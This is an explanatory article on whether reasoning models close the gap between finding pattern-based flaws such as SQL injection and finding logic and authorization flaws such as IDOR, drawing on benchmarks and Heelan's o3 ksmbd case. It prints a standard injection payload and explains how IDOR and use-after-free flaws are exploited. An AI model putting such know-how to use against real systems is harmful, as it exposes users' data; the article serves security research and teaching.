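# Do reasoning models narrow the gap on logic and authorization vulnerabilities?

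## What sets logic and authorization flaws apart, and what would count as narrowing the gap

A software vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an attacker read, change or disrupt something the program should protect. Some of these mistakes, such as letting user input become part of a database command or using memory that has already been freed, look much the same in any codebase, so an engineer who knows the pattern can search for it. Other mistakes have no common pattern, because the code runs as written and is wrong only in allowing something that this particular program should forbid.

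*No Room for Bugs* (Hellerstein, 2026) distinguishes universal properties, which every program should satisfy, from arbitrary properties, which belong to one program, such as a rule that each voter votes only once. Security flaws can be divided the same way. Here, a class of flaw is pattern-rich if a single definition, based on a recurring code shape or data flow, covers many programs. It is semantic if recognising the flaw requires working out what the particular program is meant to do. A logic vulnerability is a flaw in which the code runs as written but breaks a rule the program should enforce. Such a rule is called an invariant, and often nobody has written it down. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes logic bugs as conflicts with implicit rules.

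Conventional tools are much better at finding vulnerabilities that follow recognizable patterns than ones that depend on what the code is meant to do. Reasoning models, which are language models trained to produce a long chain of reasoning before they answer, might be expected to help most with the second kind. Whether they have done so since 2024 is an empirical question, but a tricky one, because models can get better at finding logic flaws without narrowing the gap between the two kinds.

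### Two routes behind one login check

A web application answers requests at addresses called routes, each with its own code, known as a handler. The two routes below are adapted from an example in *ABSENTIA* (Duarte, Oke and colleagues, 2026), a paper on finding access-control flaws.

```python
@app.get("/invoices/search")
@login_required
def search():
    text = request.args["text"]
    return db.query("SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE owner_id = ? "
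                    "AND note LIKE '%" + text + "%'", [user.id])

@app.get("/invoices/<int:number>")
@login_required
def show(number):
    return db.query("SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE id = ?", [number])
```

The line `@login_required` turns away anyone who has not logged in. That is authentication: it establishes who the user is, and nothing more.

The search route pastes the user's text straight into a command in SQL, a database query language. If a user searches for `' OR 1=1 --`, the quotation mark ends the search text early, `OR 1=1` is true of every row, and the two dashes turn the rest of the command into a comment, so the database returns every invoice. This is SQL injection, and a tool can catch it with a rule written before the application existed. The rule lists the functions that read input from a request (sources), the functions that run database commands (sinks), and the treatments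 that make input harmless. The tool reports any path from a source to a sink that skips these treatments. Static analysers such as CodeQL and Semgrep, which examine code without running it, include such rules for many languages.

The invoice route, by contrast, sends the number separately from the command, through the `?` placeholder, so no input can alter the query. But a customer whose own invoice is number 1041 can request 1042 and receive a stranger's. Security people call this flaw an insecure direct object reference, or IDOR. Adding the condition `AND owner_id = ?` to the query fixes it. MITRE's *CWE-639*, the entry for this flaw in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, gives almost the same example. Its page shows each user a list of their own invoices and its query is safe against injection, but an attacker can bypass the list and request another number.

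The same invoice handler would be correct in an application where a whole company shares its invoices. Because the code is identical in both applications, no analysis of the handler alone can tell which one is vulnerable. A rule could report every lookup by identifier, but it would then report all the harmless ones too. Even where invoices are private, the missing condition does no harm if another component already restricts each customer to their own rows before the handler runs, so whether a check is missing depends on the whole application.

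A careful reader would still suspect the invoice route, because the table has an `owner_id` column and the search route filters on it. That is decent evidence of what the developers wanted, but not proof, since the column might exist only for billing.

### Authorization as a relation

Duarte and colleagues represent authorization as a relation, permitted(u, r), which holds when user u may act on resource r. In the first application, it holds exactly when u owns invoice r. In the company that shares its invoices, it holds for every employee. (A fuller version would include the action, since a user may be allowed to read an invoice but not delete it.) The program has an authorization flaw if it grants any user u access to a resource r when permitted(u, r) is false. The login check identifies u but does not determine whether permitted(u, r) holds.

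A program can get this wrong by having no check, as the invoice route does, or by having a check that tests the wrong thing. It may compare the invoice's owner with an account number taken from the request, which the attacker controls, so the check is on the wrong user. It may confirm that the user owns a folder and then return an invoice from a different folder, or require the employee role where only accountants should have access. MITRE's *CWE-863* gives the example of a medical records page that reads the visitor's role from a cookie, a small piece of data stored in the visitor's browser. Anyone can edit the cookie to say "Reader" and see the records. A tool that only looks for a check will miss this flaw, because the page has one.

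Logic flaws also occur outside web applications. *Antaeus* (Armillotta, Romandini and colleagues, 2026) discusses a 2020 flaw in libvirt, a C library for managing virtual machines. One of libvirt's public functions sets how long it waits for a reply from software inside the virtual machine. Every line of the function is correct, but it lacks a call to reject clients that connected with read-only rights, so such a client can set the wait to zero and deny service to others. The function's code doesn't show that only privileged clients should change the timeout. A reader has to learn that from libvirt's connection model and from neighbouring functions, which do have the call.

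### What the labels cover

Studies usually sort flaws by their number in MITRE's catalogue, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). These are the numbers that matter most here.

| Label | MITRE's name | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| CWE-89 | SQL injection | User input alters a database command |
| CWE-639 | Authorization bypass through user-controlled key | IDOR: changing an identifier reaches another user's record |
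| CWE-862 | Missing authorization | The program performs no authorization check |
| CWE-863 | Incorrect authorization | The program performs a check, wrongly |
| CWE-284 | Improper access control | Any failure to restrict access, including failures of authentication |
| CWE-200 | Exposure of sensitive information | Information reaches someone not authorized to have it |
| CWE-416 | Use after free | The program uses memory it has already released |

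The labels are less distinct than they appear in the table. MITRE classifies IDOR (CWE-639) as a kind of incorrect authorization, but its *CWE-862* entry, on missing authorization, includes an example that is effectively an IDOR, in which any logged-in user of a message board can read a private message by supplying its identifier. A difference in score between CWE-639 and CWE-862 may therefore reflect how people labeled the reports.

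CWE-284 and CWE-200 are worse. MITRE discourages using CWE-284 for real vulnerabilities and calls it "not useful for trend analysis". In *CWE-200*, MITRE warns that people often apply the label to a consequence and overlook the cause. Both invoice routes expose sensitive information, one through injection and the other through a missing ownership check, so a set of flaws labelled CWE-200 can contain both of the classes that a comparison has to separate.

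The catalogue also rates how well each detection method works. It rates automated static analysis "Limited" for missing and incorrect authorization. One reason it gives is that some functions are open to every user by design, so a tool that reports absent checks will raise false alarms. The "High" rating for IDOR seems inconsistent with this and probably deserves little weight, because its supporting text is a general paragraph about tracing data from sources to sinks, and the identical paragraph appears under use-after-free.

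Use-after-free is a memory-safety flaw, though it is easy to mistake for a logic flaw. The program releases a block of memory, keeps a pointer to it, and later reads or writes through that pointer, by which time the block may hold something else. According to MITRE's *CWE-416*, this always results from an earlier mistake, such as two threads interfering with each other or confusion over which part of the program should release the memory. Finding one can take long and subtle reasoning, but it still counts as a memory-safety flaw because the rule against using freed memory applies to every program. A model that finds a hard use-after-free has shown that it can follow complicated code, but not that it can infer a rule specific to one program, such as who should be allowed to read an invoice.

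### Why a crash settles one kind of argument

Another advantage of memory-safety flaws for bug hunters is that a machine can confirm that they are real. A fuzzer runs software on huge numbers of generated inputs. If an input makes the software touch freed memory, the software may crash. Even if it would otherwise keep running, a checking tool compiled into it, such as AddressSanitizer, can stop the run and report the fault. An automatic signal of this kind is called an oracle. MITRE notes that AddressSanitizer reports the error condition but not the original mistake, which someone still has to find.

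When the invoice route leaks another user's invoice, the server returns a well-formed page with a success code, just as it does for the owner, and nothing crashes. A tester can log in with two accounts, compare what each one sees, and show that both can open invoice 1042, but someone must still decide whether both should be able to.

Ordinary wrong answers raise the same difficulty. *Finding Bugs* (matklad, 2026) examines an old bug in a text-matching library for Rust, which for one pattern returned the match "b" instead of the correct "zabb". Another programmer's general-purpose fuzzer had missed the bug because it had no oracle. matklad's remedy is to compare the program's output with a known right answer, such as the output of a slow but simple second version, and a fuzzer written for the purpose did find the bug. This works for an algorithm whose right answer is defined mathematically,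 but few applications have a simple second version of their access policy to compare against.

Inferring an invariant and testing it is a partial substitute. Anthropic had an AI agent do this for popular Python libraries by writing tests that check a stated property against many generated inputs. The agent found hundreds of potential bugs, and the researchers carefully reviewed each one before reporting it. A failing test confirms only that the program breaks the property the agent stated. If the agent guessed the property wrongly, for example by assuming that invoices are private, the failure looks the same as one caused by a real bug.

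### Reasoning models and scaffolds

A standard language model starts answering immediately, producing one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Telling it to think step by step makes it write out some working first. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) treats this as a middle stage between guessing answers and learning to reason. In the last stage, developers use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training reinforces the attempts that succeed. *Towards Reasoning Era* (2025), a survey that takes OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 as its leading examples, finds that the resulting chains of reasoning go deeper than the earlier, shorter ones, explore more alternatives, and go back to fix earlier steps.

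This could make a real difference on the invoice route. A model that answers at once may label the code safe because it has a placeholder and a login check. A model with room to reason can note that the invoice number comes from the user, consider who owns the invoice, recall that the search route filters by owner, and look for the same condition here. However long it reasons, it can do this only if the search route's code is in its input.

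The scaffold, the software around a model, largely determines what the model reads and in what order, and it sets the form a finding must take. A scaffold for the invoice application might list every route, give the model each one in turn with the database definitions, and accept a finding only if it includes the broken rule and a request that would break it. An unaided agent has tools for searching and opening files but no scaffold directing the search, so the model itself determines where to look and when to stop.

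A published score depends on the model, the search procedure, the context supplied and how the findings were checked. If an older standard model ran without a scaffold and a newer reasoning model ran with one, we can't tell whether the model or the scaffold caused the difference in their scores. Even with the same scaffold, a newer model usually differs from an older one in size and training data as well as in how it reasons, so the cleanest comparison is between the same model with reasoning switched on and off.

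### Keeping score

In an application with 200 routes, 10 of them flawed, a tool might report 16 routes, of which 8 are flawed. Its recall, the share of the known flaws that it reports, is 8 out of 10, or 80%. Its precision, the share of its reports that are real flaws, is 8 out of 16, or 50%. Its false-positive rate, the share of safe routes that it wrongly reports, is 8 out of 190, or about 4%. F1 combines precision P and recall R into one number, 2PR / (P + R), which here is about 62%.

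If a tool detects 80% of flawed routes and wrongly flags 4% of safe ones, about half of its reports will be wrong in a repository where safe routes outnumber flawed ones 20 to 1. On a test set of 100 flawed and 100 safe routes, the same tool would make 80 correct reports and about 4 false ones, for a precision of 95%. Precision and F1 from a balanced test set are therefore poor predictors of performance in a real repository, where flawed routes are much rarer.

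In real repositories, by contrast, nobody knows every flaw, so one of those 8 "false" reports may be a genuine flaw that nobody had noticed. Recall there covers only flaws already disclosed, and the false-positive rate usually can't be measured because no one can list the code that is certainly safe.

### What counts as narrowing

The gap is a difference between classes:

gap = score on the pattern-rich class − score on the semantic class

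A higher detection rate for authorization flaws cannot by itself show that the gap has narrowed. Suppose, with invented figures, that an older model finds 40% of injection flaws and 10% of authorization flaws, and a newer one finds 80% and 40%. The detection rate for authorization flaws has quadrupled, but the gap has grown from 30 to 40 percentage points.

The gap has narrowed if it is measured as a ratio, because the older model was four times as good at injection as at authorization and the newer one is only twice as good. Counting misses instead suggests that the gap has widened, since missed injection flaws fell by two thirds, from 60% to 20%, while missed authorization flaws fell by one third, from 90% to 60%. Both comparisons are accurate. The difference in percentage points is the better default because it shows how many more flaws per hundred get past the tool in one class than in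 the other, but anyone who claims a narrowing that holds only as a ratio should say so.

Both classes of flaw should also be tested with the same models, scaffold and metric, on tasks of roughly similar difficulty. Comparing ten-line injection exercises with authorization flaws in million-line applications mostly measures the effect of application size. The injection test also needs to leave room for improvement. If a model already finds 98% of the injection flaws, its score can rise by only two percentage points, so almost any progress on authorization will narrow the gap, even if the model has improved just as much on harder injection flaws that the test leaves out.

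### Three hypotheses

The most hopeful hypothesis is that models get better at finding semantic flaws as their general reasoning improves, because finding these flaws requires inferring what a program is meant to do. If so, semantic scores should rise when a stronger reasoning model replaces a weaker one in an unchanged scaffold. Turning reasoning on should help more with the invoice route than with the search route, where a simple rule already suffices, and so the gap should narrow. The models' explanations should also improve, stating the actual invariant (only the owner may read this invoice) where a weaker model's explanation refers vaguely to missing validation.

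The gains might instead stay in the pattern-rich classes. A plausible reason is that much of reasoning models' training uses verifiable rewards, which are given for answers a program can check. A crash or a successful injection can provide such a reward, but a missing ownership check usually can't, for the same reason that it has no oracle. If this hypothesis is right, injection and memory-safety scores will improve faster and the gap will widen. A characteristic mistake would also follow. A model that has learned what an IDOR usually looks like would flag the invoice route in the application where invoices are shared, and might keep flagging it after the developers have added the ownership condition.

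Armillotta and colleagues hold a third view, that models are already capable enough and the bottleneck is selecting and structuring evidence. Gains would then depend mainly on search and context. Adding a good scaffold should change a model's score a lot, while switching models within the same scaffold should change it little. Most misses should occur because the model never read the relevant code. If the strong form of this hypothesis is true, an older model with good guidance on where to look should beat a newer one without it.

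A result from outside security complicates the choice. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) cites earlier work reporting that this kind of training mostly makes models more reliable at reaching answers the untrained version could already reach on some attempts. That reliability may matter more for logic flaws than for memory bugs. With a memory bug, one can run a weak model fifty times and use crashes to identify the correct attempt. With the invoice route, fifty attempts produce conflicting opinions and no crash to sort them, so a model that is right on the first attempt is far more useful. If that is right, reasoning could help most where there is no oracle, even if it adds no new ability.

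To tell the hypotheses apart, a study would have to test an older and a newer model, each with and without the scaffold, on both classes of flaw. Changing only the model or only the scaffold would not show whether the benefit of one depends on the other. A scaffold that supplies the right files helps little if the model is too weak to infer the ownership rule from them, and a strong model also gains little if it never opens those files.

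## From 2024: tests on labelled code, and whether the models' explanations were right

Early studies fell far short of that design. Most gave a model a single function, without the rest of the program, and asked whether it was vulnerable. The functions came mainly from C and C++ projects and the flaws were mainly memory errors, so the results are only indirect evidence about authorization flaws. They do show how often a model can reach the right answer without understanding the code. This matters even more for authorization flaws, because they don't cause crashes that could reveal a wrong explanation.

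### A flawed function and its repaired twin

Researchers usually build these test sets from the history of open-source projects. They find a commit (a recorded change to the code) that fixed a security flaw, and label the old version of every function it touched as vulnerable. But a commit often tidies unrelated code too. In *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024) estimated that 25% of the "vulnerable" labels in BigVul, a widely used set, were correct. In some sets, up to 18.9% of the test functions were copies of functions in the training data.

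Their replacement, PrimeVul, keeps a function only if the commit changed nothing else or the public description of the flaw points to it. It also tests models on newer code than they trained on. StarCoder2, a code model with 7 billion parameters, had an F1 of 68% on BigVul and 3% on PrimeVul. Training it on PrimeVul raised its PrimeVul score only to 18%.

PrimeVul also pairs vulnerable functions with their patched versions, where the two share at least 80% of their text. The model judges each version, and the pair counts as correct only if both answers are right. For the invoice route, the patched version would be the same handler with `AND owner_id = ?` added. A model that flags every lookup by identifier would get a perfect score on a test with only vulnerable functions like this one, but it would fail the pair because it would also flag the patched version.

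GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, did badly on this test:

| Method | Both right | Both called vulnerable | Both called safe | Both wrong (reversed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with two worked examples | 5.1% | 71.6% | 21.5% | 1.8% |
| GPT-4 told to reason step by step | 12.9% | 54.3% | 24.5% | 8.3% |
| Random guessing | 22.7% | 26.2% | 26.4% | 24.7% |

Ding and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 could not beat random guessing, which is slightly harsh. A coin gives unrelated answers to the two twins, so it gets about a quarter of the pairs right by luck and reverses another quarter. GPT-4 gave both twins the same answer 79% of the time. A fairer measure is how much more often it flagged vulnerable functions than patched ones:

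share of vulnerable functions flagged − share of patched functions flagged = both right − reversed

With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 flagged 67.2% of the vulnerable functions and 62.6% of the patched ones, a difference of 4.6 percentage points. With worked examples, the difference was 3.4 points. GPT-4 was therefore only slightly able to tell vulnerable functions from patched ones, and step-by-step reasoning barely improved this. Most of the apparent gain in correct pairs came from GPT-4 giving different answers for the two versions of a function more often, sometimes correctly and sometimes with the labels reversed.

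### Names, spaces and familiar functions

A few months earlier, Ullah, Han and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Identify and Reason About Security Vulnerabilities (Yet?)*, tested what the models were reacting to. Their framework, SecLLMHolmes, has 228 code samples. They wrote 48 by hand, took 30 from real projects, and made the other 150 by editing code in ways that should not change the right answer. The samples cover eight classes of vulnerability, including use-after-free and SQL injection, but no authorization flaws.

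GPT-4 was right on up to 43 of the 48 hand-written samples. But renaming functions or variables, or adding library functions, could produce wrong answers in 17% of cases for GPT-4 and 26% for Google's PaLM 2. One PaLM 2 model correctly reported a memory overflow, but called the same code safe after the researchers added blank space.

In another edit, which is closer to authorization, the researchers added protective functions to vulnerable code but used them in a way that protected nothing. Code Llama, Meta's code model, had correctly reported that a web page let an attacker's script run in another visitor's browser. After the researchers added a useless call to `escape`, the model judged the page safe. The medical records page that reads a visitor's role from an editable cookie also has a check that doesn't protect it.

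The explanations were unreliable too. In one case, a PaLM 2 model wrote that an attacker might inject a command because the program filtered out semicolons but no other special characters, and then concluded that the program was safe.

*Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026) found that irrelevant cues outside the code still shifted results. Two researchers first sorted 14 common vulnerability classes into those with surface signatures and those that require reasoning. The halo effect, in which a good or bad impression of one thing colours the judgement of another, shifted results by an average of 17.0 points for the reasoning classes and 8.6 for the others. Anchoring, the pull of an initial suggestion, shifted them by 16.8 and 10.5. Framing affected both groups about equally. The reasoning classes include flaws found by following values or object lifetimes, so they aren't the same as semantic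 classes. But the suggested explanation is that the code looks mostly correct, so a small nudge can tip the verdict, and this fits the invoice route at least as well.

### Standard and reasoning models on the same samples

An early comparison, *Reasoning with LLMs for Zero-Shot Vulnerability Detection* (2025), included small models derived from DeepSeek-R1. With a plain prompt, the 32-billion-parameter version outperformed the other models on several vulnerability classes. But the best prompt varied with both the model and the class, and the models differed in much more than reasoning.

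*Beyond True or False* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test of six standard and four reasoning models on 114 real flaws, each in its vulnerable and patched form, for a total of 228 samples. The models also received related code, such as the functions that call the one under test. One prompt asked for a verdict and its cause, and the other named the class of flaw to look for. GPT-5 then judged whether the stated cause matched the real one. A hand check of 400 of these judgements found errors in 1.5% of those marked as matches and 9% of those marked as mismatches.

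Across the ten models, 51% of verdicts were correct with the basic prompt and 54% with a prompt that named the vulnerability class. Always answering "vulnerable" would have scored 50%. The models gave the wrong cause for 35% of their correct verdicts with the basic prompt and 26% with the class named. In one example from the paper, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly called a function vulnerable but attributed the flaw to a harmless line and described the flawed line as good practice.

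Reasoning models also gave wrong causes for some correct verdicts. Grok-4 got 128 of 228 verdicts right (56%) with the basic prompt, but gave a wrong cause for 39 of those. Leading reasoning models had F1 scores of about 60–65% for verdicts alone, but 29–50% when a detection counted only if its cause was right. Even Grok-4 and DeepSeek-R1 judged both twins correctly and gave the right causes in fewer than 30% of pairs.

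A second test, on 100 small artificial programs, gives the clearest comparison of the two groups. Lu and colleagues scored the models on the original programs, then on versions with renamed variables, inserted dead code and similar changes that left the flaw intact. The table shows F1 scores that count a detection as correct only if the model also identified the right cause. The group figures are simple averages of the published scores.

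| Models | Original, basic prompt | Reworded, basic prompt | Original, class named | Reworded, class named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six standard models | 38.7% | 15.2% | 42.7% | 31.1% |
| Four reasoning models | 75.6% | 44.1% | 91.0% | 72.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (standard) | 51.8% | 12.0% | 68.9% | 44.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 75.0% | 57.8% | 86.7% | 71.1% |

The group averages overstate the reasoning models' advantage, because half of the standard models are small, with 8 billion parameters or fewer. The two DeepSeek models are a better match because they share a base model, and R1 still has a large lead and keeps much more of its score after rewording. This is decent evidence that training a model to reason improves its explanations of simple flaws. But the benefit varied. With the basic prompt, rewording cut the scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4 from 69% to about 23%, no better than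 the standard Claude Sonnet 4.

These results don't measure the gap on logic and authorization vulnerabilities. The paper breaks down its errors on real code for the five most common classes, but all five are memory or integer errors, and the figures pool standard and reasoning models. The share of wrong explanations ranged from 52% to 73%. Naming the class cut that share from 72.5% to 52% for null pointer errors, while no other class improved by more than 6 points. Null pointer errors often come from a missing check, so models may be much better at noticing that something is missing when they are told what should be there.

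*DREA* (2026) does include a direct comparison. Its scaffold uses separate agents to explore a repository and to reason about the findings, and the paper scores results on pairs of vulnerable and patched code. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the scaffold got 69.2% of pairs right for cross-site scripting, the script flaw described above, and 71.4% for code injection. For improper access control (CWE-284), the three models tested in the same scaffold scored between 0 and 20%, at least 49 percentage points lower.

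The groups were probably very small (5 out of 7 gives 71.4%), and MITRE discourages use of the CWE-284 label. Still, the errors were what you would expect from a model that had not identified the rule. When the reasoning failed, models tended to give "insufficient input validation" as the cause, whatever the actual flaw.

### How an explanation goes wrong

Much newer models still had the same problem in October 2026. For *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning*, Hu, Ahir and colleagues (2026) had two security experts read four models' explanations of 64 use-after-free flaws and their patched versions. The models, which included GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, got 46–60% of verdicts right but identified the correct class of flaw only 3–16% of the time. Claude Sonnet 5 cited outside knowledge, such as previously reported flaws, in 44% of its answers, and 61% of those claims were false.

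The researchers then required models to fill in a structured record of each variable, operation and execution path, which software could compare with the code. They sorted the errors into eight failure modes. Some are specific to memory, such as losing track of two pointers to the same object, but a few would be just as damaging in a search for missing checks.

A model makes an external assumption when it treats a claim about code it hasn't seen as fact. Claude Sonnet 5 judged one Linux function not vulnerable, reasoning that, by convention, the kernel always calls it with valid data. A model reviewing the invoice route might similarly assume that the database layer already restricts customers to their own rows. That may be true, but nothing in the handler shows it.

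Trace incompleteness means leaving out a step that matters. A model might follow an ownership check but skip the earlier line where the program takes the account number from the attacker's request. In path fabrication, the model describes a branch that doesn't exist or gets its condition wrong, such as by falsely claiming that the handler rejects anyone who isn't the owner.

Hu and colleagues applied their checker to six models and five classes of memory and resource errors. Traces were incomplete in 31% of records with correct verdicts and 31% of those with wrong ones. Path errors appeared in 23% of records with correct verdicts and 22% of those with wrong ones. The checker is strict and can count a harmless omission as an error, so these figures probably overstate how many explanations were seriously wrong. But if the verdicts had depended on the recorded reasoning, the records with correct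 verdicts should have had fewer errors.

Those figures exclude external assumptions, the failure mode most relevant to authorization, because the checker needed another language model to detect them and the result depended on which model it used. GPT-4.1 caught between 20% and 47% of the assumptions the researchers planted, depending on the class, while Mistral Large caught at least 90%.

The closest analogue to a missing authorization check was a missing release (CWE-772), where a program never gives back a resource such as an open file. Models flagged 75% of the real cases and 73% of the safe ones, so they barely distinguished the two. The release may happen in code outside the excerpt, and the models tended to report a leak when they could not see it. An ownership check may also be outside the excerpt, since it can be in any layer that a request passes through.

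### One model with more or less reasoning

Comparisons of DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3 still involve two differently trained models, but a few experiments keep the model fixed and change only how much it reasons.

Lu and colleagues tested two small models, Qwen3-8B and a Llama model adapted by Nvidia, in standard and reasoning versions on 114 samples from SVEN, a hand-labelled set. Both models have a reasoning switch, so the two versions of each are probably the same model with the switch off and on. *SBVUL* (Pinzger, Stengg and colleagues, 2026) varied the effort setting of models locating the exploitable statements in PrimeVul functions. *SWE-Test* (2026), which scores agents on predicting inputs that trigger vulnerabilities, ran GLM-5.1 at three effort levels, with and without feedback. *RustMizan* (2026) ran Claude Opus 5 at low and high effort on 95 vulnerable Rust samples.

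| Source | Model and measure | Less reasoning | More reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, F1 with the right cause | 53.9% | 63.0% |
| Lu and colleagues | Nvidia's Llama model, same measure | 38.7% | 40.9% |
| *SWE-Test* | GLM-5.1 with feedback, pass rate | 25.0% | 38.3% |
| *SWE-Test* | GLM-5.1 without feedback, pass rate | 6.7% | 18.3% |
| *RustMizan* | Claude Opus 5, F1 for the flawed lines | 39.9% | 39.7% |

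The results are mixed. Qwen3-8B gained 9 points with reasoning, but asking its standard version to think step by step raised that version's score to 65.7%, higher than the reasoning version scored with the simple prompt. Pinzger and colleagues found that extra effort helped Claude Sonnet 5.5 but brought no worthwhile gain for Qwen 3.8 or DeepSeek V4.1. For Claude Opus 5 on Rust, the 95% interval for the change ran from −6.0 to 5.1 points, so the effect could be a modest benefit or a modest harm.

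The GLM-5.1 result is weak evidence on whether reasoning helps most where there is no oracle. High effort raised the pass rate by about 13 percentage points with feedback and 12 without. In relative terms, it rose by half with feedback and nearly tripled without it. But each rate comes from only 60 trials, and the pass rate without feedback was lower at medium effort (3.3%) than at low effort.

Nobody seems to have run the most direct test of whether reasoning narrows the gap, which is to vary only a model's reasoning and compare how its results change on authorization flaws and on injection or memory flaws.

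### The same pairs two years later

Models have improved on the PrimeVul pairs. In November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 classified 42% of pairs correctly in the scaffold built by Pinzger and colleagues, where one agent proposes exploitable statements in the code and another tries to confirm them. GPT-4 had scored 12.9%. The two figures come from different samples, and about two thirds of the newer sample's flaws date from 2021 or 2022, so Opus 5.5 may have seen some of them in training.

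The scaffold also accounts for an unknown part of the improvement. According to Pinzger and colleagues, three earlier systems used GPT-4o, a standard model. GPTLens, where one agent proposes flaws and another criticises them, got 10.1% of pairs right. VulTrial, a debate among four agents, got 18.6%. VulTriage, which adds descriptions of the code's structure and of common flaw patterns, got 33.8%. Better procedure and context more than tripled the score of the same model. This supports the view that selecting evidence is a large part of the problem, at least for these mostly memory-related flaws.

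A system called Phoenix reached 64.4% with models of only 7 to 14 billion parameters, but it wrote its description of correct behaviour using both versions of the function, the commit message and the description of the flaw. Those inputs revealed the answer, so the score is worthless as a measure of detection. The result does suggest that fairly weak models can check code against a rule once someone has written the rule down.

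### Rules enforced elsewhere

Ding and colleagues acknowledged that judging a lone function "may be asking an impossible question", since other parts of the system may clean its inputs or guarantee some property. PrimeVul's pairing method makes this worse for authorization flaws, because it discards any function whose text is the same before and after the fix. Suppose the developers fixed the invoice application by making the database layer return only the customer's own rows. The handler would be identical before and after, so the flaw would never enter the test.

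Pinzger and colleagues had a similar problem when labelling exploitable statements. They replaced four pairs because the flaw was a missing statement whose effect appeared only in other functions. That was reasonable for their purpose, but such flaws are among the most important for authorization.

Access to the repository helps when the context is missing relevant code. In a small trial, Lu and colleagues let two coding agents retrieve their own context. On the measure that requires identifying the right cause, Claude Code scored 78.5% and Codex scored 81.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's best score with the same basic question and fixed context was 74.6%.

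Pairs have another weakness that more code won't fix. A model could pass the invoice pair with a crude rule that reports the handler if it has no ownership condition and clears it otherwise. The same rule would wrongly report the handler in the company where everyone shares invoices. A pair changes the code but not the policy. To test whether a model can infer the policy, researchers would need to put an identical handler in two applications with different access rules and give the model enough of each application to tell them apart.

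## May 2025: OpenAI's o3 and the use-after-free in Linux's ksmbd

Those tests used flaws that people had already found and labelled. In May 2025, the security researcher Sean Heelan described how o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI had released a month earlier, found an unreported flaw in ksmbd, a file server that runs inside the Linux kernel. His account is titled *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899, a remote zeroday vulnerability* (2025). A zero-day is a flaw unknown to the software's maintainers, and a CVE number identifies a specific flaw.

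Heelan had been auditing ksmbd by hand. He sent o3 code and instructions through OpenAI's API. The model had no tools and no scaffold (software that directs the search), so it could read only what he gave it, and he in effect directed the search himself.

### Connections, sessions and users

SMB is the protocol that Windows and many other systems use to share files over a network. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *KSMBD* page, the ksmbd server does performance-critical work, such as reading and writing files, inside the kernel and leaves jobs such as managing user accounts to an ordinary program outside it. The server processes clients' commands in parallel on separate threads, so two commands can use the same data at the same time.

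A client opens a connection to the server and logs in, which creates a session. In SMB version 3 and later, the client can bind a second connection to the same session, for instance to move data faster. The session's record in memory includes a pointer, `sess->user`, to a separate object describing the user's account. Both bugs in Heelan's post are mistakes about when the server may free that object.

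### The bug Heelan already knew

Heelan had found CVE-2025-37778 himself and used it as a benchmark. The bug is in the code for logging in through Kerberos, an authentication system common in company networks. If the session is already valid when the server processes a login request, the server frees the old user object and calls another function to supply a new one. That function can return without supplying one, according to NVD's *CVE-2025-37778 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database. The pointer to the old user object then still leads to the freed memory, and the server goes on to use it.

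To find this bug, a reader has to work out how the session can already be valid at that point, then notice that some paths never replace the user object and that later code still uses the pointer. Heelan thought he could walk a colleague through it in ten minutes. The ksmbd functions on the path from an arriving packet to the bug total about 3,300 lines.

Heelan wanted to choose the model's input in a way that an automated tool could copy. He took the handler for the session setup command and every function it calls, up to three calls deep, and added the code that receives requests, picks a handler and closes connections. This came to about 3,300 lines, or 27,000 tokens. But he relied on what he already knew about the bug. He picked this handler because he knew it contained one, and he stopped at a depth of three because that was enough to include the relevant code.

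Heelan's prompts also gave the model guidance. The file *system_prompt_uafs.prompt* tells it to look for use-after-free flaws caused by dangling pointers, which point to memory the program has freed. It also tells the model to check every condition along the path and to report nothing rather than speculate. The file *ksmbd_explainer.prompt* describes the server's architecture, lists which parts to trust, and mentions that "concurrent processing is possible", but it doesn't mention that two connections can share a session. Heelan compared writing the prompts to saying a prayer, and had not measured whether any of the wording made a difference.

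### A hundred runs each

| Model | Code supplied | Runs that found the Kerberos bug |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | About 3,300 lines | 8 of 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | About 3,300 lines | 3 of 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | About 3,300 lines | 0 of 100 |
| o3 | About 12,000 lines | 1 of 100 |

On the smaller input, o3 found the bug in 8 runs and concluded in 66 that the code had no bug, and Heelan counted 28 false reports. These add up to 102 for 100 runs, so either one figure is slightly off or some runs produced more than one report. About 22% of o3's bug reports (8 of 36) were right.

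Heelan described the result as a two- to threefold improvement over Sonnet 3.7, but that estimate is uncertain. If the two models were equally good, chance would split 11 hits at least this unevenly about one time in five. The evidence that o3 beats Sonnet 3.5 is much stronger, because equally good models would rarely split their hits 8 to 0.

The comparison also does not isolate reasoning. Sonnet 3.7 has an optional thinking mode, and Heelan does not say in his post whether he turned it on. In a Hacker News discussion of the post, *I used o3 to find a remote zeroday*, the commenter KTibow suspected that he had not, because Sonnet's report mixed its working with its findings. Even if KTibow is right, o3 and Sonnet come from different companies and differ in far more than whether they reason before answering.

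### All the handlers at once

Heelan then gave o3 the handlers for every SMB command, about 9,000 lines in a single file, along with the connection code, for a total of about 12,000 lines, or 100,000 tokens. He wanted to know whether a simpler tool could give the model entire files instead of selecting code for each command.

o3 found the Kerberos bug in only 1 of 100 runs, down from 8. The drop is unlikely to be luck, and the model and the bug had not changed, so the extra code is the obvious explanation. The narrow search produced about thirty times as many hits per input token, but only because Heelan knew which handler to search. For this bug, the choice of code mattered at least as much as the choice between o3 and Sonnet 3.7.

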